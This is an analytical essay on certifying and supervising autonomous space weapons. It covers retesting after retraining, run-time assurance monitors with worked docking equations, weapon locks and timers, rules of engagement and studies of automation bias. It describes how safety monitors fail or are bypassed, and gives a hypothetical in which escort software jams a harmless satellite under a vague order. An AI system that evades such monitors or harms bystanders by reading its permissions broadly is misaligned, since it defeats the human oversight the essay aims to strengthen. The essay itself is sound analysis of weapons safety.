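In the United States, an autonomous weapon programme collects an accepted list of risks, test reports, legal approval and, for some weapons, three signatures from the senior review, but no single certificate that the weapon is safe. A one-page summary of the result would help. For an escort, the page could name the exact hardware and software, the stretch of orbit the escort may patrol, the objects it may act against and what it may do to them. It should also give the measured error rates, the number of trials behind them and the date on which approval ends. If the evidence supported only jamming, an official could then approve the escort to jam after two independent alarms but not to destroy anything.

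A certificate covers only the software that testers examined. After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires further testing of any change, to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states, such as patrolling, tracking or ready to fire, and check the state transition matrix, which records how the weapon can move from one state to another. If an update lets an escort go directly from patrolling to ready to fire, the office may order a new operational test of the whole system.

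This check can miss changes caused by retraining. A retrained escort may have the same states and routes between them, yet move from tracking to firing on weaker evidence. The directive's general duty to test changes still applies, but the retraining does not meet its clearest condition for a full new test. The last column of this table is a proposal.

| Change | What the directive requires | Sensible addition |
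| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected format for reports to the ground | Tests that safety features still work | Replay of a fixed set of approaches |
| New state, or new route to firing | Tests of the new state; for a new route, possibly the whole system again | Renewed certification before use |
| Retrained network with the same states | Tests that safety features still work | New trials on hidden data, and a fresh failure rate |
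| No new software, but new enemy behaviour | Monitoring to decide whether more tests are necessary | Suspension of automatic fire until testers have covered the new behaviour |

Replaying recorded approaches makes frequent retesting practical, but a team that sees the same recordings after every update will gradually fit its software to them. An independent office should therefore keep some recordings hidden and replace them regularly. Recordings also cannot show how the other craft would respond to a different maneuver. If the new network moves the escort earlier than the old one did, the other craft might react differently, and only a simulator or a live exercise can show how.

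Monitoring after deployment would supply evidence that trials cannot. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft programme that would let Pentagon staff and contractors report cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or performs much worse than it should. They could also report events that could foreseeably cause harm. This last category is the most useful for orbit, because an escort should very rarely fire but might come close to a wrong decision many times a year.

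A programme could allow an urgent security fix to be installed before testing is complete, provided the escort loses its authority to use force until then. The escort would continue to watch, warn and report. Commanders will dislike this restriction during a crisis, but even a small, urgent change needs testing. DART's engineers, who also had a deadline, left a change to a single number untested.

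## Limits built into the spacecraft

A certificate can restrict an escort satellite to one stretch of orbit, but when the satellite is out of contact, only onboard controls can enforce that limit. Engineers can limit the spacecraft's movement with software that checks each steering command, and they can limit the weapon with locks, timers and switches. The published evidence is much better for the limits on movement.

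### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance is a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex controller when its command would break a safety limit. It repeats these steps, often several times a second:

1. Sensors and navigation software estimate the spacecraft's position, speed and orientation.
2. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as firing a thruster for one second.
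3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the spacecraft.
4. If the result stays within the limits, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, a verified backup controller takes over, or the monitor alters the command just enough to keep within the limits.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the network. The method works with any controller, including a person with a joystick.

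Satellites already have a crude built-in limit called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground, which protects it but stops its mission. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory project, known as STARS, that looked for gentler interventions. The project's software enforces 14 limits at once, including limits on speed, fuel, temperature, battery charge and where sensors may point. One rule requires that, if the thrusters fail, the spacecraft will drift past its neighbour without hitting it.

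### A speed limit that depends on distance

The clearest worked example comes from Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. Kerianne Hobbs, who led the STARS work, is one of the authors. A 12-kilogram spacecraft, the "deputy", approaches a passive one, the "chief". The deputy's position relative to the chief has three parts: x points away from the Earth, y points along the chief's direction of travel, and z is at right angles to both. One prime mark means velocity and two mean acceleration:

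x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + Fx/m

y″ = −2nx′ + Fy/m

z″ = −n²z + Fz/m

F is the thrust in each direction, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, here 0.001027 radians a second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The terms containing n describe how motion along the orbit also pushes the deputy up or down, which is why it cannot simply steer straight at the chief. The equations are approximate and assume that the chief is in a circular orbit and the deputy is fairly close to it.

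The main safety rule sets a maximum speed in metres a second, with distance in metres:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 4n × distance

At one kilometre, 4 × 0.001027 × 1,000 is 4.1, which brings the deputy's speed limit to 4.3 metres a second. The table also gives the shortest time in which the deputy could reach the chief while obeying the rule, and the time an attacker would need at 50 metres a second.

| Distance | Maximum speed | Shortest time to contact | Time at 50 m/s |
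| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 4.3 m/s | 12.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 4.5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 10 m | 0.24 m/s | 45 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

For a military spacecraft, the extra minutes may matter more than the gentle arrival, because they give its operator time to notice a mistaken approach and the other satellite's owner time to ask about it.

A spacecraft that obeys the limits now may be moving too fast to obey them ten seconds later. Dunlap and colleagues therefore distinguish the "allowable set", all the positions and velocities that satisfy the limits, from the "safe set", those from which the deputy has enough thrust to keep satisfying them. At a distance of one kilometre and a speed of 4.3 metres per second, the deputy's speed limit falls by about 0.018 metres per second every second. Its one-newton thrusters can slow it by 0.083 metres per second every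 second, more than enough to stay within the falling limit.

At ten kilometres the same rule would allow a speed of 41 metres a second, and the deputy would have to brake about twice as hard as it can. The paper's proof that the deputy can always follow the rule appears to leave out the deputy's mass, so it misses this problem. With the mass included, the thrusters are strong enough as long as a second rule caps speed at 10 metres a second along each axis. The omission is harmless in this example, but for a weapon, someone outside the programme should check this kind of arithmetic. The STARS project's prototype control screen lets operators turn off individual limits, and an operator who turned off a cap like this one could unknowingly make another limit impossible to enforce.

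### Switching and filtering

The simplest monitor switches to the backup when the next command would leave the safe set. A smoother kind, the filter, intervenes gradually. It calculates a margin, h, which here is the permitted speed minus the actual speed, and requires that

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α grows with the margin. If α(h) = 0.1h, a deputy travelling 1 m/s below its speed limit may reduce that margin by at most 0.1 m/s each second. When the margin is down to 0.1 m/s, it may shrink by at most 0.01 m/s each second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's request among those that satisfy this condition.

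Dunlap and colleagues simulated an aggressive docking controller that started 9.85 kilometres away, ignored the limits and, on its own, broke them. They added four monitors in turn, two that switched and two that filtered, and each kept the deputy within the limits. The simplest switch took the least computing time. The filter that used a written formula for the safe set took about three times as long, and the two monitors that predicted the backup's path took 11 and 13 times as long. One of those two also switched rapidly between the controller and the backup, which would be hard on real thrusters. The comparison covers only one simulated docking approach per monitor, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

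Two of the monitors used a backup that steers the deputy onto an ellipse around the chief, where it can coast without fuel. A deputy 500 metres above the chief would need to be moving backwards relative to it at about one metre a second. It would then circle the chief once per orbit, reaching a kilometre ahead and a kilometre behind. The equations leave out drag and the Earth's uneven gravity, which would slowly distort this path. The ellipse is a good place to wait after a fault if the chief is one's own satellite, but another owner might see a military spacecraft circling its satellite for no stated reason.

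### Evidence outside simulation

The STARS team tested its software on drones that flew as if they were satellites, and the drones stayed on task and within limits despite noisy measurements. On processors suitable for spacecraft, most versions of the monitor finished in under two milliseconds. The team also found that networks trained with the monitor on, and without a penalty when it intervened, came to depend on it in risky situations and did not learn to behave safely themselves.

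*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns European Space Agency guidelines for close approaches into filters, including one that keeps the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped corridor. It shows reviewers how to translate a written rule into one a computer can enforce, but the filters have been tested only in simulation.

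*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) provides the best flight data. It appears to describe the CubeSat flight that the Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July. The neural network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It maintained that separation from the Sun throughout. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came too close to the chosen direction for the network to meet both requirements, and it correctly turned the sensor away. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with other flight hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

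The score from the "watchdog", which predicts when the network will perform badly, began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left its target. This early warning is encouraging, but the network was making the right choice, so a system that automatically switched to a backup when the score fell might have replaced a working controller.

The guardrails, the flight's run-time assurance, ran only in shadow mode, and the researchers left their results to future work.

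Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor that can adjust only high-level commands, such as where to go next, cannot directly enforce limits on speed or turning force. Different companies may build the different control layers, so the buyer has to secure access to the lower ones before signing the contract.

### What the monitor cannot know

The docking equations include positions, velocities, thrust and mass, but not who owns a spacecraft or its operator's intentions. A monitor built on them will slow an escort equally well whether the escort is approaching an attacker or a weather satellite, and it will not prevent the escort from pointing a jammer at either.

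Weapons that work by collision pose a more basic problem because a docking monitor is designed to prevent impact. An operator has to lift that limit at the moment of attack, when a mistake would do the most harm. The monitor could still confine the attack to a certain region, end it after a certain time, or cap the fuel it uses.

The monitor also depends on the position estimate. If the navigation software puts a satellite one kilometre away when it is 100 metres away, the monitor will permit 4.3 metres a second, seven times the correct limit. At that speed, the two would collide in 23 seconds. DART's collision avoidance failed in this way.

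An opponent who manoeuvres adds another uncertain quantity, its acceleration. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a filter that keeps one spacecraft outside a zone around a pursuer. The filter needs the pursuer's acceleration and estimates it by assuming a particular style of pursuit, which a real opponent may not follow. The design sensibly treats this filter as an extra layer and relies mainly on other protection.

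The proofs also do not supply the probability of a safety violation, which a certifying official would want. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such filters certify safety on an assumed model and do not let a designer set a tolerated probability of violation. A guarantee that depends on the model being right is weaker than a guarantee that fewer than one in 10,000 approaches will be unsafe, and someone still has to test how often the model is wrong.

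### The loss of Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi shows what can happen when a spacecraft responds to a false reading by trying to protect itself. The 2.7-tonne satellite broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes the probable sequence of events.

The Hitomi satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their small errors with a star tracker, a camera that uses the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. After Hitomi turned to face a distant galaxy, the estimated gyroscope error stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, probably because the star tracker's data never reached the calculation. As a result, the software registered the motionless satellite as rotating. To counter this, it changed the speed of a reaction wheel, a flywheel for turning the satellite,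 which made the satellite start to rotate.

Momentum built up in the wheel. Magnetic coils should have removed it, but they did not work properly with the satellite pointing the wrong way. The software then detected a critical situation and switched to a safe mode that fired the thrusters. The thrusters' control settings were wrong, and the firing probably made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and other parts tore off. According to SpaceNews, controllers had updated a setting after Hitomi extended an instrument boom, and may have done so incorrectly.

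Two separate safeguards failed here. The control system accepted a false estimate without checking it against the satellite's sun sensor, which JAXA says the system did not use to determine orientation. The backup was supposed to be dependable, but someone had changed its settings after launch. A run-time assurance system needs at least one sensor that the main controller does not rely on, and engineers have to retest the backup whenever the spacecraft's shape, mass or settings change.

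The satellite was lost even though ground stations received data from it three times after the trouble began, for about 13 minutes each time, and the data showed the wrong orientation. The last contact ended roughly half an hour before the estimated break-up.

### Limits on the weapon

No armed force appears to have published a standard for weapon locks on spacecraft. The options here are proposals, mostly borrowed from other weapons.

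**Flight and weapon software should run on separate computers.** The flight computer should have no electrical means of firing. The weapon computer would have its own power switch and accept only a few simple messages from the flight computer, so a fault or bad update in the steering software could not release the weapon by itself. This works well for a projectile or a jammer, but it cannot fully work for a craft that rams its target, because the engine is the weapon. The best substitute may be a separate controller on the fuel valves that limits how much the craft can change its speed until someone raises the limit.

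A hardware timer can disarm a weapon by cutting its power after a set period unless a new command arrives. If accidental firings occur at a constant rate while the weapon is armed, an escort satellite armed for 10 hours a year has less than 1/800 of the risk of one armed all year. A ground station can renew the command at any time for a satellite in geostationary orbit. A satellite in low orbit with one contact every 90 minutes and a 30-minute timer would be armed only a third of the time, so keeping it armed continuously would require either relay satellites or a longer timer.

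Firing the weapon requires **two independent commands**, one to arm it and one to release it, with different codes sent through different equipment. If each channel independently lets through one false command in a million attempts, both would let one through once in a trillion. That figure does not hold if both channels use the same software or if one person holds both codes. The rules on use specify who may send each command, but the hardware has to enforce the separation.

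**Protected objects.** The weapon computer can hold a list of satellites that it must never engage. But if a protected satellite manoeuvres and the tracker loses its identity, the weapon no longer recognises it as protected and may fire on it. A list of permitted targets fails more safely, because the weapon does not fire on anything it cannot match to the list. A cautious designer would use both lists and also block any shot that could strike a protected object behind or beside the target. An attacker could still shelter close to a protected satellite, and the defender would have to accept that.

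### When contact is lost

A satellite may be unable to distinguish an attack on its radio link from an ordinary equipment fault. The designer has to define lost contact in advance. Suggested definitions include a missed scheduled pass in low orbit, or several minutes without an authenticated signal in geostationary orbit. The satellite also needs a default action for when contact is lost, and the best one depends on the system.

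| System | Default after losing contact | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orbiting jammer | Stop transmitting | The rest of the jamming mission |
| Inspector near a foreign satellite | Move to a path that cannot lead to a collision | The inspection |
| Escort | Keep recording and warning; lose the power to destroy | A last-ditch shot for the satellite it guards |
| Boost-phase interceptor | Disarm when the current arming period ends | Coverage, if an enemy can keep the link down |

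The Space Review article makes a sound case for letting a satellite dodge autonomously while its link is lost, but that case does not justify letting it destroy things. The article itself calls for hardware locks built in from the start, because adding them later would fail. It also proposes that the satellite keep a tamper-proof record of every decision it makes out of contact, for commanders to audit afterwards. The record would require few resources, but commanders could not retrieve it from a satellite that never regains contact, so a second spacecraft should hold a copy where possible.

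### Nuclear-weapon locks

Nuclear weapons have the strictest locks in the American arsenal. Under two-person control, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons assigned to NATO forces. Other devices keep a warhead safe until it has been subjected to the physical conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a launch.

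The design goal is a chance of accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Nobody can prove a one-in-a-billion chance by testing, so designers use several simple devices in series, each of which fails in ways they understand. An accident in 1961 showed why they need several. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a detonation.

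The device that responds to physical conditions may transfer best to orbit. An escort's weapon could stay locked until a simple range sensor, separate from the recognition software, detected an object less than ten kilometres away and approaching. Software that mistook a distant satellite for an attacker could not fire at it. However, the sensor would still unlock the weapon if a civilian satellite drifted that close.

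Codes and two-person control transfer less well to spacecraft. They prevent unauthorised use, but an authorised officer with the right code can still be wrong about the target. They also depend on people having access to the weapon or a link to it. For decades, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside, partly because they might lose contact with their commanders. The Navy instead required several crew members to act together. A satellite that loses contact has no crew to do this, which is a strong reason for it to hold fire by default.

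### Laser clearance

The other American precedent, the Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016), already applies to space. It is the current form of a rule that dates back to at least 2000 and is meant to prevent lasers pointed at the sky from damaging or dazzling satellites that happen to cross their beams.

US Space Command must set up a process to review any proposed laser use that could send light above the horizon or into space, according to the registration instructions of the Laser Clearinghouse (2025), the military office that handles these requests. The owner first registers the laser's characteristics, and the office assesses what the beam could do to satellites. Space Command can then either direct the laser's use to avoid important objects in space or certify the owner's own method of avoiding them.

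In predictive avoidance, computers predict when a satellite will cross the laser's beam, and the operator keeps the laser off at those times. The interruptions can be short. A satellite 500 kilometres overhead crosses the sky at nearly one degree a second, so a safety margin of one degree on each side would keep a fixed beam off for little more than two seconds. DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), a course description from a professional society for directed-energy weapons, calls predictive avoidance a critical part of testing the Pentagon's laser systems.

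Foreign satellites may get protection too. The *Standard Centralized Predictive Avoidance Plan* (2014) covered "U.S., friendly, and other space operations". A handbook from the Laser Clearinghouse (2022) standardises messages between laser operators and the office and sets an extra requirement for lasers in the two higher categories.

This is the better model for a list of protected objects because an office outside the weapon programme handles the satellite data, the default is not to fire when a protected object may be in the way, and the option of certifying an owner's method would suit a weapon that has to make the check on board. But the system deals only with accidental illumination of bystanders. It does not check whether the intended target is the right one, and its predictions can be no more accurate than the tracking data.

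### Locks that disable a defence

Military users have good reasons to distrust locks. A lock may jam, a code may arrive late, or a timer may run out during an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force once set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. Whether or not Blair was right, designers should expect users to bypass a lock that they think will get them killed.

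If two locks in series each fail at random to open once in 1,000 attempts, they stop about 2 shots in 1,000, far fewer than the 30 in 1,000 already lost by requiring three sensors to agree. Jamming is a bigger problem than these random failures because an enemy chooses when to do it. If the escort always disarms when its link fails, an attacker can disarm it by breaking the link.

A longer arming period partly solves this problem. If commanders arm an escort for six hours at the start of a crisis, and the timer runs whether or not the link works, an enemy who jams the link after one hour still faces an armed escort for five more. But if the two governments agree to a ceasefire in the second hour, nobody can send the escort a new order. Commanders should therefore make the arming period no longer than the time for which they are willing to let the weapon act on an outdated order.

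A second answer is to remove powers in stages. An escort that loses contact could give up its power to destroy the attacker but still jam it or move between it and the guarded satellite. The guarded satellite could also dodge. An enemy would then gain less by cutting the link. Sending commands by several independent routes, including relays through other satellites, would also make the link harder to cut. In a similar argument about flight safety, Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor can keep the mission going by altering a bad command, whereas safe mode would stop it.

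An intruder can also exploit limits on movement. If an escort must always stay a kilometre from other spacecraft, an intruder that keeps approaching can force it away from the satellite it guards or make it waste fuel. It helps to rank the limits so that, near the guarded satellite, the escort slows down or stops before it retreats. The prototype screen in the STARS project lets operators do this, and a planned timeline would show when the monitor intervened and why. Repeated interventions caused by the same intruder would be useful evidence of its intent. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet measured whether the screen helps operators understand what is happening.

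The lock also needs protection from software updates. It adds little security if an attacker, or a programme team in a hurry, can change it in the same way as the rest of the software. Fixing the limits permanently before launch would prevent this but would leave no way to correct a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to fix an outer limit in hardware and allow radio commands to tighten it but not loosen it. Even then, the lock checks commands and not whether sensor readings are accurate, so an enemy who causes false readings can still get a properly authorised weapon to fire at the wrong object.

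The objection to locks is weakest for an escort, because its owner can prepare for the loss of the satellite it guards. It is strongest for a boost-phase interceptor, which has to be armed before the launch it is meant to stop, and whose failure could let a missile destroy a city. A government that wants such interceptors ready at all times cannot rely much on expiring timers or a second command, so it has to rely almost entirely on the interceptors recognizing their targets correctly.

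## Authorising use, supervising it and responding to errors

A lock or timer on a weapon enforces a decision somebody has already made about who may use it, against what, and for how long. In US forces, those decisions appear in rules of engagement, which are orders stating who may use force, when and how.

### Who may order an attack

Clayton Swope's CSIS study of rules of engagement for space describes two kinds of rules. Standing rules are always in effect and let commanders at every level defend their forces with the least force that will stop an immediate threat. Mission-specific rules apply once a commander receives authority for a particular operation, and they also cover force used for purposes other than defence.

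The standing rules are hard to apply to satellites because it is often unclear what counts as an immediate threat. Swope thinks a missile flying towards a military satellite clearly counts, even though it may not endanger anyone's life. He is less sure about GPS jamming or an imaging satellite that helps an enemy target troops. The imaging satellite is the most important case because Gen. Schiess says his orbital weapons can defend against "space-enabled attacks".

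The right response to a hostile satellite can be hard to judge. Bombing its ground station might stop it without creating debris, but could kill staff there to protect equipment. *Self defence in outer space*, a legal article, stresses that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate, or it may count as an unlawful use of force. These requirements apply even when a general has authorised the attack.

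Swope gives several reasons why senior leaders have kept authority over space weapons to themselves. Some satellites warn of nuclear attack, so a government may misread interference with them. Satellites also depend on ground stations around the world, so a commander in the Middle East who disables one may affect operations in another commander's region. Few officers have experience with these weapons. Training can fix that, but the risk that a government will misread interference with a missile-warning satellite would remain.

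Control of ground-based jamming has already been delegated to other commands. In Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*, Lt. Gen. Zellmann explains that these commands have to time the jamming to fit their own operations. Space Command has kept control of the other space weapons. This division is close to Swope's proposal to delegate reversible effects and keep irreversible ones at a higher level, but Zellmann sorted the weapons by their location and targets. A jammer in orbit would therefore stay with Space Command even though its effect is reversible. In the article, he doesn't say who inside the command may fire, or whether the defense secretary must agree first.

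In a notice of 14 October, Schiess told members of the Space Force to make decisions at all levels under "mission command", according to The Vanguard USA's *Gen. Schiess lists Space Force priorities, on-orbit weapons*. Under mission command, a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. This works well for manoeuvring a satellite but is riskier for attacking one, because a junior officer who understands the aim may not know that the target also serves another country's nuclear forces.

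### Approving each attack or a kind of attack

A commander can approve every attack individually. For example, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war against Iran, a Space Force specialist in the Middle East received a "priority target package" with one objective, according to Defense Daily's *At Outset Of Epic Fury, Space Force Used Electronic Weapon System*. Somebody else had apparently chosen the target, and she reconfigured the weapon and attacked the target electronically. She kept working as missiles approached her site, until her commander pulled her from the console, Schiess said in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. Individual approval ties each attack to a named target and to people who can answer for it. It also requires planning time and a working link, and in this case it required an operator within range of enemy missiles.

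The alternative is advance authorisation, in which a commander approves a kind of attack before anyone knows whether it will be needed. The permission should limit the target type, region, duration and effect. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), a civilian engineering paper, proposes something similar for ordinary satellite operations. Under its proposal, people approve types of action in advance only at the last stage, after operators have watched the software respond to past mission data and can relate its behaviour to mechanisms they understand.

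Deep-space missions will need advance instructions because radio signals take so long to reach them. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes a hypothetical probe at Neptune, where a signal takes about four hours each way. Operators would tell the onboard planner what they want and later assess what it did. Operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried the proposed tools, and the researchers judged the tools suitable. However, an enemy would search an escort satellite's instructions for loopholes, a threat the Neptune probe would not face.

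The main weakness of advance authorisation is that the commander decides without seeing the event. If something unforeseen happens, the software still applies the rule, whereas under case-by-case approval a person has to deal with it. A force should therefore approve attacks individually wherever there is time, and write advance permissions only for cases where there is not.

### A specimen authorisation

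This specimen is for an escort guarding a missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. It is an illustration and does not come from any armed force.

> From 06:00 to 12:00 UTC on 3 March, Escort 2 may jam the approach radar of a spacecraft within 30 kilometres of Satellite A if (1) two independent kinds of sensor predict that the spacecraft will hit Satellite A within ten minutes, (2) Escort 2 has warned the spacecraft by radio and it has not changed course, (3) Satellite A cannot move clear safely, and (4) Escort 2 has identified the spacecraft and it is not on the protected list. Escort 2 must stop jamming when the sensors no longer predict a collision or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. It may not jam the spacecraft's command link. Any other force requires a new order from the commander of US Space Command. This permission ends at 12:00 even if Escort 2 loses contact.

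The distance follows from the time limit, since an attacker moving at 50 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes.

Suppose instead that a hurried officer writes that Escort 2 "may jam any spacecraft making a threatening approach". A commercial satellite 20 kilometres away develops a stuck thruster and starts drifting towards Satellite A at two metres a second. It would take nearly three hours to arrive, but the escort's software has learned to treat unexplained motion towards the guarded satellite as threatening, so it jams the commercial satellite's command link at once.

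The order permits this because "threatening" is so vague. The jamming also blocks the owner's command to close the thruster valve. The satellite keeps drifting closer, and the escort treats this as further evidence of an attack. A supposedly reversible weapon could therefore help cause a collision.

Under the specimen, the escort could not jam the radar until impact was ten minutes away, which would leave well over two hours to telephone the owner. If the owner could not fix the fault, Satellite A would move. The owner could still send commands even if the escort jammed the radar.

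The stricter wording leaves Satellite A less protected in two cases. Jamming a radar does not affect an attacker that steers by camera, and the fourth condition prevents the escort from acting against an attacker it cannot identify. In both cases, the force would have to rely on moving Satellite A and might lose the satellite. A commander who will not accept that risk can write a broader permission, but should then list the harmless events that would also meet its terms.

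### AI initiates, a human monitors

The Pentagon's doctrine anticipates a smaller role for humans. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its doctrine for joint targeting, the process by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's account. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, but it envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

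Changing the operator's role from initiating attacks to monitoring them matters most when the operator does nothing, for example because they are distracted or absent. An attack that they must initiate then does not take place, whereas one that they only monitor goes ahead.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes future systems, because the official was describing present ones. But "critical" needs a definition, since an officer might reasonably consider ten minutes of jamming routine.

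The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and says that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders have only Bloomberg's excerpts of the current one. Those excerpts concern targeting in general and do not mention space weapons.

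Space Command already uses AI for planning. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-day meeting in November 2025 at which more than 70 leaders used AI tools to help draft the command's annual campaign order. Staff checked the results, a process one organiser called "AI generated, human curated". People can do this over four days, but they may not be able to do it while an escort waits to fire.

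### Time and workload

Suppose an intruder ten kilometres away is approaching at 50 metres a second and will arrive in 200 seconds. A supervisor might need 30 seconds to notice the alarm and open the right display, 60 to compare the sensor data with the catalogue, and 90 to reach the intruder's operator. That leaves 20 seconds to decide and send a command. If a second escort raises an equally urgent alarm at the same time, the supervisor will have no time to look at it. These durations are guesses, and a force should measure its own in exercises.

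Time pressure also affects how people use the machine's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions if they had little time to observe the situation first. They were less likely to follow a suggestion blindly if they had enough time to think after receiving it. An operator who has been watching an approach for hours is therefore a better safeguard than one just woken by the alarm.

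The number of satellites per operator matters too. If each satellite raises one alarm a day at a random time, and each alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, an operator with one satellite is busy for 0.7 percent of the day. An operator with 20 is busy for 14 percent, so about one alarm in seven arrives while the operator is still dealing with another. The real risk is higher, because a solar storm or a coordinated attack would set off many alarms at once.

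In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored several drones and rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. The median rating was 66 to 72.5 in the simpler scenarios and 84.5 to 86 when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded wrongly. Showing each event next to the drone's response helped. However, the participants were not trained operators, and the ratings measure how hard the work felt, not how many mistakes participants caught.

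Satellite operators are trained, but they work rotating shifts on systems that engineers designed to need minimal intervention, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021). A supervisor of escorts could go months without making a real decision and then face one in the middle of the night.

### Reliance on the machine

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. The closest evidence comes from an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to classify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

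When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials. The estimate was 18.2 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. Both estimates adjust for differences such as knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds. The cadets' military training may explain the gap, but the experiment could not establish that. Public familiarity with AI had also grown in the three years between the tests.

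If an escort wrongly proposes an attack in one of every 1,000 harmless approaches, and its supervisor accepts 8.3 percent of those proposals, supervision reduces the rate of wrongful attacks to about one in 12,000. That is still roughly ten times the limit of one in 115,000 worked out earlier for a weapon that destroys satellites.

Even this estimate may be optimistic, because it comes from the easier rounds, in which cadets could check the answer against the picture. An escort's supervisor may see only data from the same sensors that caused the escort's error. The cadets also answered before they saw the advice, so they had to change their answer to go along with a mistake, whereas a supervisor with a veto can let one through by doing nothing. Where time allows, the screen should prompt the supervisor for their own judgement before it displays the machine's.

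Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random under both labels, so the label did not predict its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in practice if the label were accurate. An operator who hears that an escort has passed certification will probably defer to it more, even in conditions that the certificate does not cover.

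People can also wrongly overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They also report that cadets and members of the public both rejected an AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to use because it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

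Space operators may be less prone to automation bias than most experimental subjects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on work suited to their expertise. But the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much even though they were professionals whose mistakes could kill allies.

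A conscientious supervisor can also check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Asking an officer "are you sure?" is therefore a poor safeguard. It would be better to require the officer to establish a specific fact that could prove the escort wrong, such as whether the other satellite's owner has reported a fault. The study involved code, not weapons, but the same mistake seems easy to make with orbital data.

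*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI system's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. For an escort, this would mean showing the supervisor the track, the disagreements between sensors and the alternatives the software rejected, well before it proposes an attack.

Removing options that software judges unsafe can make a supervisor's job easier and improve safety, but it may leave the supervisor with no real responsibility for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI let participants choose from six actions, or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. The simulated AI was always right, but an escort's software will sometimes be wrong. If the escort's screen offers only "approve", the officer's main role is to take the blame for the software's errors.

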